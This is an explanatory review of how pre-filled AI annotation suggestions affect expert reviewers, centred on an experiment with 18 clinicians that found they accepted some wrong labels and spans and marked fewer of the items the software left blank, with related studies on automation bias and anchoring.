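# Pre-populated AI suggestions and human agency in expert annotation

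## Expert annotation and the ways AI can assist it

In expert annotation, people with specialist training mark and classify items in data. For example, a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, or a physician records each disease, drug and procedure in a hospital note. An annotation in text consists of a span, the stretch of text the annotator marks, and a label, the category or vocabulary concept the annotator assigns to it. The work is slow, so software now often fills in annotations before the specialist starts, and the specialist accepts, changes or deletes them. Researchers want to know how this affects the specialist's own contribution, and in particular whether specialists still look for what the software missed.

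Much of the evidence comes from clinical notes, where clinicians record a lot of patient information only as free text. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) explains that allergy alerts, disease registries and research queries cannot use shorthand such as "hct" or "lap chole" until somebody links it to a standard terminology. Laypeople cannot do this linking, and privacy rules limit who may see the notes.

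Expert annotation can be laborious. In *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025), six annotators with clinical backgrounds spent four weeks on 272 hospital discharge notes and produced 74,808 annotations, about 275 per note. Projects of this kind normally train annotators until they agree before starting. This team found that impossible because every new note raised new edge cases, so it held weekly meetings instead. According to *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026), two people independently annotated about 70% of the items, with a third voting on disagreements, and a later quality review still changed around 4.5% of the annotations. The labels still cover only about 3% of the concepts the annotators could have used.

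Researchers use such labels directly to define a cohort, a group of patients with known conditions. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs) using a manual chart review that had recorded the other illnesses of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital. Researchers also use labels to train models, and a few extra examples help most with rare concepts. To test models, they need a gold standard, a set of annotations that they treat as correct. Some keep software out of the gold standard through blind annotation, as in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), where the annotators never saw model output.

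### One sentence from a clinical note

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), an MIT study of 18 clinicians from nine US medical institutions, illustrates what the specialist has to decide with the example "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". This means that a patient received carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, through an artery for triple-negative breast cancer, and that the drug will now be stopped.

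The annotator first chooses the spans, five in this case, and leaves words such as "given" and "her" unmarked. The annotator then maps each span to a concept in a medical vocabulary, usually SNOMED CT, which has more than 400,000 concepts in the version Levy and colleagues describe.

| Span | Correct concept and its code | Readings to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Pt | Patient (C0030705) | physical therapist, prothrombin time, posterior tibial pulse |
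| carbo | Carboplatin (C0079083) | Carbo-dome |
| ia | Intra-arterial (C1561451) | intra-articular (into a joint) |
| TNBC | Triple-negative breast cancer (C3539878) | |
| dc | Discontinue (C1706472) | discharge from hospital, Doctor of Chiropractic |

An abbreviation's most frequent meaning is a poor guide to what it means in a particular sentence. *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction* (Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) examined a training set in which "pt" occurred 17 times and meant prothrombin time, a blood-clotting test, in 15 of them. A program that always chose that meaning would score 88% without being able to tell the meanings apart. It would also get the example sentence wrong, as would any program trained only on that set, because the set's annotation rules covered problems, tests and treatments but left out "patient".

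Choosing spans is harder than the example suggests. "Dirty UA" means an abnormal urine screening, while the "UA" inside it means urinalysis, a procedure, so one phrase can contain two items to mark. The vocabulary is also uneven. SNOMED CT has a concept for a severe asthma exacerbation but none for a severe exacerbation of COPD, another lung disease. When Agrawal and colleagues had two people annotate the same passages, they marked 1,571 different spans between them, but both marked only 73% of these. They agreed on at least one concept for 83% of the shared spans. Many of the differences came from tired annotators skipping terms they had already marked earlier in the note. Habit also played a part in the 272 discharge notes, where Songsiritat found the abbreviation "pcp" marked at every occurrence in 32 notes and at none in 38.

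Some items do not map to exactly one concept. "Sputum" fits two equally well, and other items fit none. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* reports that around 30% of the annotations in one collection of intensive-care notes have no concept identifier.

### From a search box to full automation

With search only, the annotator makes every decision, including the tedious ones. They find the item, think of a query, read the results and decide when to stop looking.

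Label recommendations come later, after the annotator has decided that something is worth annotating and where it begins and ends. In Levy and colleagues' tool, highlighting "ia" brings up ten candidate labels, and the annotator picks one or searches further. The tool looks for exact matches among the vocabulary's synonyms, then for near matches by word stem, and ranks ties by how many synonyms a concept has, a rough proxy for how common it is. In their walkthrough, the list for "carbo" omits carboplatin, so the annotator has to notice the omission and type the name.

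A tool can also show a proposed annotation beside the item and leave the record empty. *SemClinBr* (2020), a project on Portuguese clinical notes, comes close to this. Its assistant proposes annotations from earlier work and vocabulary lookup but does not pre-annotate the text. The proposal may draw the annotator's attention to an item, so the annotator no longer chooses spans entirely alone. But nothing is recorded unless the annotator enters an answer.

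Pre-populated suggestions change that starting point because the software marks the span and assigns the label before the person has read the sentence. In the tool of Levy and colleagues, a box already surrounds "TNBC", and the annotator can accept the annotation with one click or use other buttons to change or discard it. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a cardiology expert corrected ten pre-annotated notes by adding missing items, relabelling wrong ones and deleting false ones. Any suggestion such an expert leaves unchanged stays in the data. The practice is common. According to *A method for named entity normalization in biomedical articles*, software marked the NCBI disease corpus, a widely used collection of research abstracts, before 14 annotators worked on it. For *ClinicalMC* (2026), an LLM divided patient records into courses of treatment, and clinicians then verified the result.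 The reviewer still judges each suggestion and, at least nominally, is still responsible for finding everything the software missed.

When labelling is automatic and nobody reviews it, people choose only the system and its instructions. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a process close to this, in which an LLM adjudicates the annotations and experts review only the low-confidence cases and a random sample.

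For dense clinical annotation, the results so far do not support removing the human reviewer. On 18 October 2026 the best system on the SNOMED CT benchmark scored 0.5387, where 1 means that every character of every concept matches the gold standard. Agreement between the human annotators was 0.85, which the organisers treat as the practical ceiling. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even in the set-up most favourable for finding items, Opus 4.6 missed nearly half of them, and about 11% of the codes it produced did not exist.

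The company behind that study sells a competing product and used it to re-annotate the test notes, so the misses partly reflect the company's own view of what counts as an item. Anyone can check the invented codes against the published vocabulary, so that finding doesn't depend on the company's view. Newer models may miss fewer items and invent fewer codes.

### Why reviewing differs from creating

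Pre-populated suggestions are meant to free annotators' attention. Clinical notes are full of items like "hypertension" that software labels reliably, and Agrawal and colleagues hoped that annotators could concentrate on the hardest 20 to 30%. They also expected suggestions to relieve fatigue. *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018) cites earlier work that found time savings of 13.85% to 21.5% per item. The argument assumes that annotators will use the attention they save on the unmarked text, and better software cannot settle whether they do.

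Reviewing a suggested annotation may involve less scrutiny than creating one. Someone who creates an annotation has to read the sentence first, while a reviewer starts with an answer and needs a reason to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, borrow an explanation from survey research, where one coder checks another's classification while looking at it. On this account, people try to limit mental effort, so they may accept an answer without working through the case. They rely on rules of thumb, and trust in the source or liking for it can override the evidence. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so an odd suggestion looks as if it has a reason behind it. Beck and colleagues derived experimental tests from all of these ideas except the expectation of logic, which they had no way to observe.

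The effort is lopsided too. Accepting takes a click. Rejecting may mean searching a vocabulary of 400,000 concepts for something better.

### How suggestions fail, and how to measure the response

A suggestion system can attach the wrong label to a real item. In the example sentence, labelling "dc" as "discharge" would be this kind of error. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the software labelled a patient's persistent cough with "persistence", a concept that means mental perseverance. A system can also choose the wrong span, either by misplacing its boundaries or by marking a word that is not a clinical item, such as "sister". It can also miss an item entirely.

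Much of the problem is that systems miss concepts. Davidson and colleagues examined 1,260 concepts that all three winning systems in their competition handled very badly. Counted by characters of text, 43% of the outcomes were missed spans and 42% were spans given another concept's label.

Ordinary checking also leaves out misses, because it covers only the annotations the machine made. Users of *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for annotating characters in fiction, grade 100 random machine annotations, and its documentation includes a warning that these grades do not cover omissions.

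Measuring what a reviewer does therefore takes several numbers. Suppose a note contains 20 items according to the gold standard. Of the software's 16 suggestions, 12 are right, three have the right span but the wrong label, and one marks a word that is not a clinical item. The other five items have no suggestion. The reviewer wrongly changes one of the 12 right suggestions. She fixes two of the three wrong labels, accepts the third, and deletes the suggestion that marks a non-clinical word. She then finds and correctly labels three of the five unsuggested items, which leaves 18 annotations, 16 of them correct.

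| Measure | Formula | Reviewer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | correct annotations ÷ items in the gold standard | 16/20 = 80% |
| Precision | correct annotations ÷ all annotations | 16/18 = 89% |
| Undercorrection | wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions | 1/4 = 25% |
| Overcorrection | right suggestions changed ÷ all right suggestions | 1/12 = 8% |
| Unsuggested recall | unsuggested items annotated ÷ all unsuggested items | 3/5 = 60% |

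The software alone had a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%, so the reviewer improved on it. A colleague who annotates the same note without suggestions might get 16 of the 20 items right, including four of the five that the software would have missed. Both people would then have an overall recall of 80%. Only unsuggested recall, which is 80% for the colleague and 60% for the reviewer, reflects the difference in initiative.

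The comparison works because researchers can calculate unsuggested recall even for people who never saw a suggestion, by checking which items the software would have left blank. Levy and colleagues call this measure "nontrivial span recall" and count an item as found if the person marked the span, whatever the label. The formulas for undercorrection and overcorrection come from Beck and colleagues, whose task includes a suggestion for every case, so unsuggested recall does not apply to it.

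Faults in the gold standard affect all five measures. Songsiritat describes a system that answers "renal calculus" where the annotators chose "staghorn calculus", a particular type of kidney stone. Exact matching gives that answer zero, the same score as an unrelated disease. Levy and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking clinicians' unexpected labels by hand, without knowing who had chosen them, and adding the correct ones to the gold standard.

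### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s, chiefly by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. They distinguished errors of commission, where a person acts on the system's wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In annotation, accepting a wrong label is an error of commission, and passing over an item because it has no box around it is an error of omission. Beck and colleagues note in their literature review that people can also show the opposite tendency, often avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall.

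Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgement. Beck and colleagues credit the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1974. A colleague's guess can have the same effect as a machine's, so anchoring does not depend on using or trusting a machine. It grows stronger when people have little time to decide. Anchoring could explain why a reviewer settles for a label close to the suggested one. It explains a skipped item less well, because the software gave the reviewer no answer to start from.

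## An experiment with 18 clinicians

Levy and colleagues studied whether clinicians given automated suggestions still correct the software's mistakes and look for what it missed. Earlier studies of pre-annotation had generally used two to four annotators and compared their finished work with a gold standard or with each other's. That comparison cannot distinguish an annotator's own mistake from a software mistake that the annotator let through. Levy and colleagues recruited 18 people, put known errors into the software's suggestions, and logged what each person did for about eight hours. They presented the results in May 2021 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

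### Participants, notes and scoring

Participants needed at least two years of medical school and experience with clinical notes from US healthcare. Eight were third-year medical students, six were fourth-years and four had graduated. Most were still in training, though Levy and colleagues call them clinicians and domain experts. The participants worked remotely for $20 an hour.

Each clinician annotated six sections of de-identified notes from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records. Three sections belonged to Stage 1, which tested label recommendations, and three to Stage 2, which tested pre-populated suggestions. In each stage, participants annotated the first section on a video call while thinking aloud, and the other two alone with screen recording on.

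Before Stage 1, the clinicians heard a 30-minute talk on the annotation rules and practised on eight snippets. After each snippet, the tool showed their annotations beside the correct ones, with a score. The practice snippets contained correct and incorrect suggestions in about the same proportions as the real notes, so the clinicians could learn how far to trust the suggestions. They practised on four more snippets before Stage 2.

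The gold standard, from Agrawal and colleagues, contained 335 annotations for the Stage 1 notes and 449 for the Stage 2 notes. The main score was total recall, which requires both the correct span and a correct label. A score of 100% is unrealistic, since Agrawal and colleagues' two annotators individually marked only 82% and 91% of all the spans the pair found.

### Stage 1: recommending labels

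In Stage 1 participants chose every span themselves, and only the help with labels varied. Levy and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The None group (five people) had only a search box.
- The Standard group (six people) also saw ten recommended labels, which included a right one 83% of the time.
- The Weakened group (seven people) saw the same lists with some right labels deliberately taken out, so that a right one appeared 73% of the time.

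Levy and colleagues removed labels from about a tenth of the 335 items. They removed a label only where the note's wording did not match any name or synonym in the vocabulary, so that a better search term would still find the label.

Recommendations made labelling faster. The median time from highlighting a span to choosing its label was 3 seconds in both groups with recommendations and 6 seconds in the None group. When the list had no right label to begin with, people took 10 seconds, the same as the None group on those items, so looking through the list did not measurably slow them down. These figures exclude the time spent reading and looking for the next item.

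The Standard group also made more annotations, an average of 375 per person compared with 337 in the None group. Levy and colleagues think the recommendations made the work less tiring, though they did not measure fatigue. Median total recall was 80% in the Standard group and 76% in each of the other two. The difference between Standard and None was not statistically significant. There was no sign that recommendations lower recall, but a small loss could easily go undetected in groups of five and six people.

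Levy and colleagues also counted how often the clinicians searched for labels beyond the suggested list, which they treat as an objective measure of trust. They grouped the items by whether the suggestions included a correct label.

| Items | Where a right label appeared | Standard group searched | Weakened group searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | in both groups' lists | 17% | 17% |
| Difficult | in neither group's list | 85% | 82% |
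| Weakened | only in the Standard group's list | 15% | 73% |

On easy and difficult items the two groups behaved almost identically. They searched about one time in six when the list contained a correct label and more than four times in five when it did not. Nobody told them which lists were complete, so they must have judged each list as they went. Accuracy on the difficult items was also only slightly lower with the lists, with median total recall of 49% and 48% in the two groups that had them and 52% in the None group.

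The Weakened group did worse on the weakened items, with total recall averaging 53%, while the other two groups averaged 76%. The None group had only the search box, so the labels could be found by searching. Some people in the Weakened group recorded that no label existed, as one did for "Diastolic CHF", a form of heart failure. Others settled for a close but inexact label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have found "echocardiogram".

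Skipped searches could account for nearly all of this loss. If the Weakened group had succeeded as often as everyone else when they searched and never when they did not, they would have succeeded in 73% of 76% of cases, or about 55%.

Levy and colleagues suggest that people expected the software to suggest the right labels for these items and so searched less than they did for difficult items (73% against 82%). The lists could also explain the difference. For a difficult item, the software had found nothing suitable, so the whole list may have looked wrong. For a weakened item, it had found the right label and probably some similar ones, and the similar ones stayed on the list. More plausible wrong labels would also reduce searching, whatever people expected, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Both imply that people need to be most careful when a list is almost right.

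### Stage 2: filling in annotations beforehand

For Stage 2, Levy and colleagues randomly reassigned the same people to four new groups. Everyone now saw the Standard recommendations whenever they highlighted a span. Three of the groups also received notes that already contained suggestions.

| Group | People | What they saw on opening a note |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (control) | 3 | plain text |
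| Standard | 4 | suggestions for 76% of the items |
| Augmented | 5 | the same suggestions, with a flag for high or low confidence |
| Weakened | 5 | the Standard suggestions, plus others on spans that nobody should mark |

The Standard suggestions covered every item whose text exactly matched a name or synonym in the vocabulary. All of their spans and 85% of their labels were right. Across the three notes, there were roughly 340 suggestions, about 50 of them with a wrong label, and about 110 items had no suggestion. The extra spans in the Weakened group were real mistakes by cTAKES and MetaMap, two widely used extraction programs.

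Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. On the same items, the median clinician in the control group got both the span and the label right 86% of the time, so the suggestions included some items that clinicians working alone would have missed or mislabelled.

The clinicians also rejected most of the wrong labels. The median clinician accepted 17% of them, or eight or nine out of about 50. Most accepted between 10% and 20%, but one accepted 8% and another 58%.

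In some cases, many clinicians accepted the same wrong label. Ten accepted "persistence", the mental trait, as the label for a persistent cough. For a patient with apical ballooning, in which the tip of the heart bulges, the software suggested "balloon dilatation", a procedure in which a doctor widens a narrowed passage with a balloon. Six clinicians accepted that suggestion.

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since a medical student knows the difference between a bulging heart and an inflated balloon. The tool displayed each concept's category, which was wrong in both cases, and had a button that showed the definition. Nobody who accepted these labels used the button. Levy and colleagues conclude that these annotators made snap judgements from the concept's name.

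The confidence flags made no noticeable difference. People in the Augmented group accepted wrong labels about as often as the others, and one wrote that they did "not pay too much attention to the symbols". The flags were also not very informative. Of the labels marked with a red exclamation mark for low confidence, 70% were right, while 10% of those marked with a star for high confidence were wrong. Since about two-thirds of the suggestions had a star, around 40% of all the wrong labels were starred. With five people in the group, the experiment could only have detected a large effect. Levy and colleagues accept that a more prominent design might work better.

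The five people in the Weakened group kept wrong spans more often than wrong labels. They kept 33% of the wrong spans on average, and the most careful person kept 16%, while the group accepted a median of 20% of the wrong labels. Some of the spans they kept were plainly malformed. Two people kept "medical conditions. Exam", which runs across the end of a sentence, and three kept "of the superior segment branch", which starts with a stray "of the". Nobody in the other groups marked either span, or the non-clinical word "sister", which the software had also marked. This is good evidence that the suggestions introduced errors that people would not have made on their own.

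Levy and colleagues found no sign that the bad spans made people warier of the labels. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) reported that annotators reviewing pre-filled marks on translation errors accepted 84% of the marks in the document just before a set of deliberately planted mistakes and 73% in the document just after. The drop may be short-lived, since the comparison extends only to the next document.

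### Fewer additions of their own

The most important result is that the median person given suggestions marked 58% of the roughly 110 items that had no suggestion, compared with 74% for the median person in the control group.

Levy and colleagues also compared each person's unsuggested recall with that person's score in Stage 1, when nobody had pre-populated suggestions. Between the stages, unsuggested recall rose by an average of 4% in the control group and fell by an average of 12% in the group with suggestions. These figures appear to be percentage points, judging by the individual scores in the paper. Only one person did better with suggestions than without.

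The gap was widest for compound terms, where median unsuggested recall was 31% for people with suggestions and 64% for the control group. Everyone in the control group marked "RV thrombus" (a clot in the heart's right ventricle) and "decompensated CHF" (heart failure that has got worse), but only about half of the people with suggestions did.

Partial marking may explain some of this. Under the annotation rules, reviewers should mark both the long phrase and the shorter terms inside it, and "CHF" is a common term of the kind exact matching finds. A reviewer who sees a box around "CHF" may assume the whole phrase is done. If so, some of the missing annotations are less serious than they sound, because the record would still include the heart failure, though not that it had worsened.

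The screen recordings also show that some of the faster participants accepted suggestions in under a second each. Their main tactic was to deal with all the suggestions first and then scan the rest of the text for missing items, by which time the note already looked mostly finished.

People with suggestions still had slightly higher total recall than the control group, because their gains on the suggested items outweighed their losses on the others. Total recall therefore did not show the drop in initiative.

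### What participants thought had happened

In the exit surveys, everyone who was asked about the items the software had left blank said the suggestions had made those items easier to annotate. Levy and colleagues print four of the answers beside each person's recall on unsuggested items.

| Person | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Comment on adding new annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 37% | Made sure to "double check" for parts without annotations |
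| B | 71% | 56% | Reviewed sections for misses, but found the marking "fairly comprehensive" |
| C | 68% | 58% | Found it easier to scan the unmarked parts |
| D | 63% | 62% | Had more "mental bandwidth" for the unmarked text |

Person A describes deliberately checking for missing items, yet had by far the largest drop of the four. Person D was nearly right, since their recall barely changed. People also misjudged the software. One participant thought 95% of the suggested labels were correct but had accepted only around 80% of them.

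Levy and colleagues take the survey answers as evidence that people did not notice the change in their own behaviour. Person A's answer fits that reading well, but the general answer fits it less well, because "easier" does not mean "more thorough", and someone can find a job easier because they are doing less of it. It would have been better to ask people to estimate what share of the unmarked items they had found, then compare the estimates with the scores. Still, nobody mentions doing less in the answers that Levy and colleagues report, so a team that relied on its annotators' impressions would probably not have learned of the problem.

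Participants were also enthusiastic about the time they had saved, but the measured savings were mixed. They took a median of 5 seconds to handle an entirely correct suggestion, while the control group took 7 seconds to label the same kind of item. When the suggested label was wrong, they were 5 seconds slower on average than people starting from scratch. They also spent an average of 5 seconds on each wrong span. Whether suggestions save time therefore depends on how often they are right, and Levy and colleagues call the gains in their experiment slim. Very fast participants tended to make more errors. The person with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels was among the slowest, taking almost twice as long as the median.

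### Whether skill protected anyone

Being good at the task did not visibly protect people from the effects of the suggestions. The person who accepted only 8% of the wrong labels had below-average total recall for their group in Stage 1, and the person who accepted 58% had above-average accuracy for theirs. Stage 1 performance did not predict the loss of initiative either. Its rank correlation with the drop in a person's unsuggested recall was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, and was not statistically significant.

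Levy and colleagues conclude from this that susceptibility is independent of competence, but the sample is too small to establish that. With 14 to 17 participants, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.7. A strong protective effect of skill looks unlikely, because it would make the correlation clearly negative. A weak protective effect is still possible, as is a tendency for the best annotators to lose the most. The participants also had similar levels of training, so the experiment cannot show how a physician with 20 years' experience would behave.

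Only the five people in the Weakened group saw wrong spans. Levy and colleagues report that those who kept more of them also accepted more wrong labels, with a correlation of 0.70. If this pattern holds, some people trust software more than others. But with five people, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, nearly a quarter of the time.

Other studies offer limited evidence on both points. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* included one expert, who was slightly less likely than the nonexperts to fill in what the software had missed. This result points the same way, but one expert is too few to generalize from. Beck and colleagues found that people who liked AI less accepted fewer wrong suggestions, which would fit a difference in attitude rather than skill, but over half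 of their annotators did not answer the survey on attitudes.

### How far to trust the results

The weakest part of the experiment is the Stage 2 control group, which had only three people. Its median of 74% is the middle person's score, and one unusually thorough or careless member could have moved it a lot. The result for compound terms has the same problem, since "everyone in the control group" means those three people.

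Comparing each person's recall between the two stages gives stronger evidence. Of the 14 people in the groups with suggestions, only one improved. If each had been as likely to improve as to get worse, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. So something very likely lowered their recall. The suggestions may not have been the only cause, because everyone did Stage 1 first and the two stages used different notes. Harder notes or growing boredom could have had the same effect.

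The main evidence against those explanations is that the control group improved slightly, but this again depends on three people. Levy and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in the change between stages between people with and without suggestions (p = 0.01). The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but its size is uncertain. A larger study could easily find a gap well below or above 16 points.

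Some details of the paper also do not add up:

- The four groups in Stage 2 sum to 17, although Levy and colleagues write that the same 18 people took part. They do not account for the other person, who would matter a good deal in a control group of three.
- They give the number of wrong spans as 21 when describing the design and as 32 when reporting the results. The percentages probably rest on 32, because five out of 32 is 16%, the most careful person's score, and no whole number out of 21 gives that figure.
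- They put the share of suggestions with a right label at 85% in one place and 81% in another.

None of these discrepancies would reverse a finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures. The tool can also copy a person's annotation to later occurrences of the same term, as a suggestion to confirm. Levy and colleagues do not state whether the control group had this feature in Stage 2. If it did, even the control group was reviewing some pre-populated suggestions, and the comparison may understate their effect.

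Levy and colleagues point out that the work was low-stakes. Participants faced no consequences for mistakes, and people might take more care if a patient's treatment or their own job depended on the result. But real annotation projects can last weeks, and annotators often work unobserved, whereas these participants did a third of their sections with a researcher on the call. It is hard to know whether ordinary working conditions would make the problem better or worse.

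The software is the most dated part of the experiment, since its suggestions came from exact text matching. Levy and colleagues applied the matching to spans from the gold standard, so the Standard suggestions never marked text that should have been left unmarked. In that respect, participants had better help than real programs offered at the time. When Agrawal and colleagues tested MetaMap and cTAKES, the programs found 64% and 52% of the spans, respectively, and got the concept right for under half of all items.

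LLMs have since changed what software can do with clinical notes. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, an LLM agreed closely with human reviewers on a well-defined extraction task, cut the time needed by more than 90%, and found an outcome the reviewers missed. An LLM that takes context into account is less likely to label a cough "persistence", but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot for the same reason. The 17% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how people would handle them.

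The case for combining people and software has held up better. Levy and colleagues' participants achieved about 70% total recall on procedures and 80% overall, while cTAKES found only 24% of procedures and about half of all items. People contributed most where the software was weakest. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of data extraction from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, found that LLMs and people still fail in different ways. As long as that is true, software cannot replace what annotators add themselves.

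These weaknesses affect the Stage 1 results on searching the least. Thirteen people had recommendations, each made hundreds of choices, and the difference between searching 17% and 85% of the time is too large for a few unusual participants to explain. The finding that people keep wrong spans they would never have marked themselves also holds up, though the exact rate is uncertain. The null results for confidence flags and for skill are the least reliable, because the groups were too small to rule out effects large enough to matter.

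### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication, so the evidence for the drop in unsuggested recall still comes from a single experiment. Repeating it should be feasible because the research group offers its annotation tool publicly through clinicalml, and the notes come from a database that other researchers already use.

The most similar later test involved research staff who check whether cancer patients qualify for clinical trials. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised comparison of staff alone, AI alone and the two together on hundreds of real patient records. Parikh, who co-led the study, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff with AI were right 76% of the time and staff alone 71%. Both took about 37 minutes per chart. Parikh thinks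 the staff with AI used the time it saved them to check its work.

But where the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who did not. This agrees with Levy and colleagues' finding that some wrong suggestions get past trained people. The study does not test initiative, because staff checked patients against set eligibility criteria rather than deciding for themselves what in the record to annotate.

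A study with a more reassuring result has the same limit. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) compared people who corrected a parser's analysis of sentence structure with people who did the analysis from scratch. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long, and the corrected analyses were no worse. But a parser normally gives every word a place in the sentence, so people correcting its work have few if any missing annotations to overlook. Correcting a complete analysis can therefore be safe even if people who review a partly annotated clinical note stop looking for what was left out.

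## Accepting suggestions that are wrong

To correct a wrong suggestion, a reviewer has to read it, doubt it, check it against the source and replace it with a better one. If any of these steps fails, the suggestion stays. The clinicians in the MIT experiment who accepted "persistence" for a cough probably never doubted the label, since none of them opened the definition. Other reviewers might check a label but not know enough to see that it is wrong, or see the mistake and leave it because finding the right concept is too much trouble. All of these reviewers undercorrect, but a reminder to check would help only those who didn't check.

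The median clinician at MIT accepted 17% of the wrong labels. In other studies, people accepted between one in seven and more than half of the wrong suggestions. These rates differ partly because researchers count different things, and they are less informative than the reasons people accept wrong suggestions.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues' experiment helps separate these reasons, because they controlled both the mistakes and the effort of correcting them. They paid 2,784 crowdworkers in the US £1.95 each to check ten greenhouse gas figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those elsewhere in its value chain. Workers marked the figure as correct or incorrect, and the rules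 for a valid figure were available at the bottom of the screen.

The AI did not exist. Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that LLMs had made in their earlier work on such reports. They then varied three conditions at random, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to reject it.
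- Half saw three right suggestions at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

After the first three tables, every worker saw the same seven suggestions in random order, four wrong and three right. Beck and colleagues scored only these seven, measuring accuracy as the share that a worker judged correctly. A worker who accepted everything would score 43%, and one who rejected everything would score 57%. The average was about 67%, not far above the score for rejecting everything.

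Workers caught some kinds of mistake far more often than others. They rejected 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, such as another year's, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules. Anyone who checks a mistyped figure against the table will see that it is not there, but a figure that breaks a rule does appear in the table and looks correct to a worker who has not understood the rule.

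The 31% for rule-based mistakes seems to rest on a single table, from the airline JetBlue, because only two of the ten tables had very low accuracy and the other, from BlackBerry, had a correct suggestion. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable. On the BlackBerry table, 79% of the workers rejected the correct suggestion. To judge it, they needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from the average mix of the local grid or from their own electricity contracts. Both tables suggest that workers went wrong because they lacked knowledge.

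The timings fit this explanation. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, and they took just as long over the suggestions they misjudged as over those they judged correctly. People who accepted mistakes without checking would have been faster on the screens they got wrong. Many of the workers therefore probably did check the table but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The MIT clinicians, by contrast, had the medical knowledge but did not use it.

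Taking more time did not reliably make workers more accurate. In the regression analysis, slower workers accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also changed more of the right ones. The simple correlation between a worker's total time and accuracy was close to zero.

### When a correction takes more work

Workers who had to type in the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues had predicted this from survey research, where people learn to give whichever answer avoids a follow-up question. In their abstract, they present the result as evidence that requiring corrections reduces engagement and leads people to accept errors.

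The workers who had to type in a figure were still slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), because they also left more of the right suggestions alone. Each worker saw four wrong and three right suggestions, so a gain of two points means overcorrection fell by roughly five points or more. In a regression that accounted for attitudes, demographics and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but those workers still rejected fewer suggestions and overcorrected less.

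The requirement therefore made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified. One possible reason is that workers who have to supply a better number may drop the objection if they cannot find one in the table. Whether this reluctance does harm depends on how often the suggestions are wrong and which kind of mistake is worse. If a second person checks every rejected figure, a needless rejection wastes a minute, while a wrong figure that nobody rejects ends up in the data.

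The accuracy measure also does not take into account the numbers workers typed in. Rejecting a wrong figure counts as correct even if the worker replaced it with another wrong one, so the measure shows how well people detect errors but not how well they repair them.

The other two conditions made no meaningful difference. Workers who saw three mistakes at the start were no more careful with the remaining seven suggestions than workers who saw three correct ones. In the machine translation study, by contrast, annotators became more sceptical after a run of planted mistakes, at least for one document. The crowdworkers may not have noticed some of the early mistakes, so those mistakes would not have reduced their trust in the software.

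The bonus was worth more than a third of the basic pay, but only one worker in ten could earn it, so many may have thought it out of reach. A bonus also doesn't help workers who have never heard of concepts the task involves, such as location-based accounting. Beck and colleagues suspect that the workers were already doing their best and that the difficulty of the task held them back.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no group that worked without suggestions. Their experiment therefore cannot show how many of the errors came from the suggestions, because someone who misunderstands the rules could also pick the wrong figure from an unmarked table.

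### Experts given wrong advice

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (2023) tested how automated suggestions affect derivative classifiers, technical experts who decide how secret a US government document is by comparing it with a classification guide. Correct suggestions made them more accurate than they were without suggestions, and wrong ones led to more errors.

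Classifiers took about as long with wrong suggestions as they did without the tool. If they had accepted the suggestions without checking them, they should have finished sooner, as they did with correct suggestions in one of the two assessments. They may instead have read the passage with the suggested answer in mind and found support for it, which would be closer to anchoring than to carelessness.

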